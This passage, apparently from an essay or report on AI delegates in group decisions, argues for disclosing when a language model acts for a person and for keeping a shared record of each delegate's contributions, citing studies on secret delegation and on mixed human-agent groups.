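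Hiding the delegate would avoid adverse reactions to it, and the evidence that secrecy backfires is weak. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, some participants could hand their decisions to a language model without the other side knowing, and they did so for about 41 percent of decisions. People who could not tell whether they faced a person or a model received about the same payoffs as people who knew they faced a person. The case for disclosure therefore rests mainly on the other members' right to know whom they are dealing with. Participants in the study generally considered open delegation appropriate.

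Members should also be able to see what each delegate has given. When Fernández Domingos and colleagues mixed three people with three agents, 80 percent of the people in groups that missed the target thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more. Without a record open to everyone, members may blame a delegate that has contributed its share, along with its principal.
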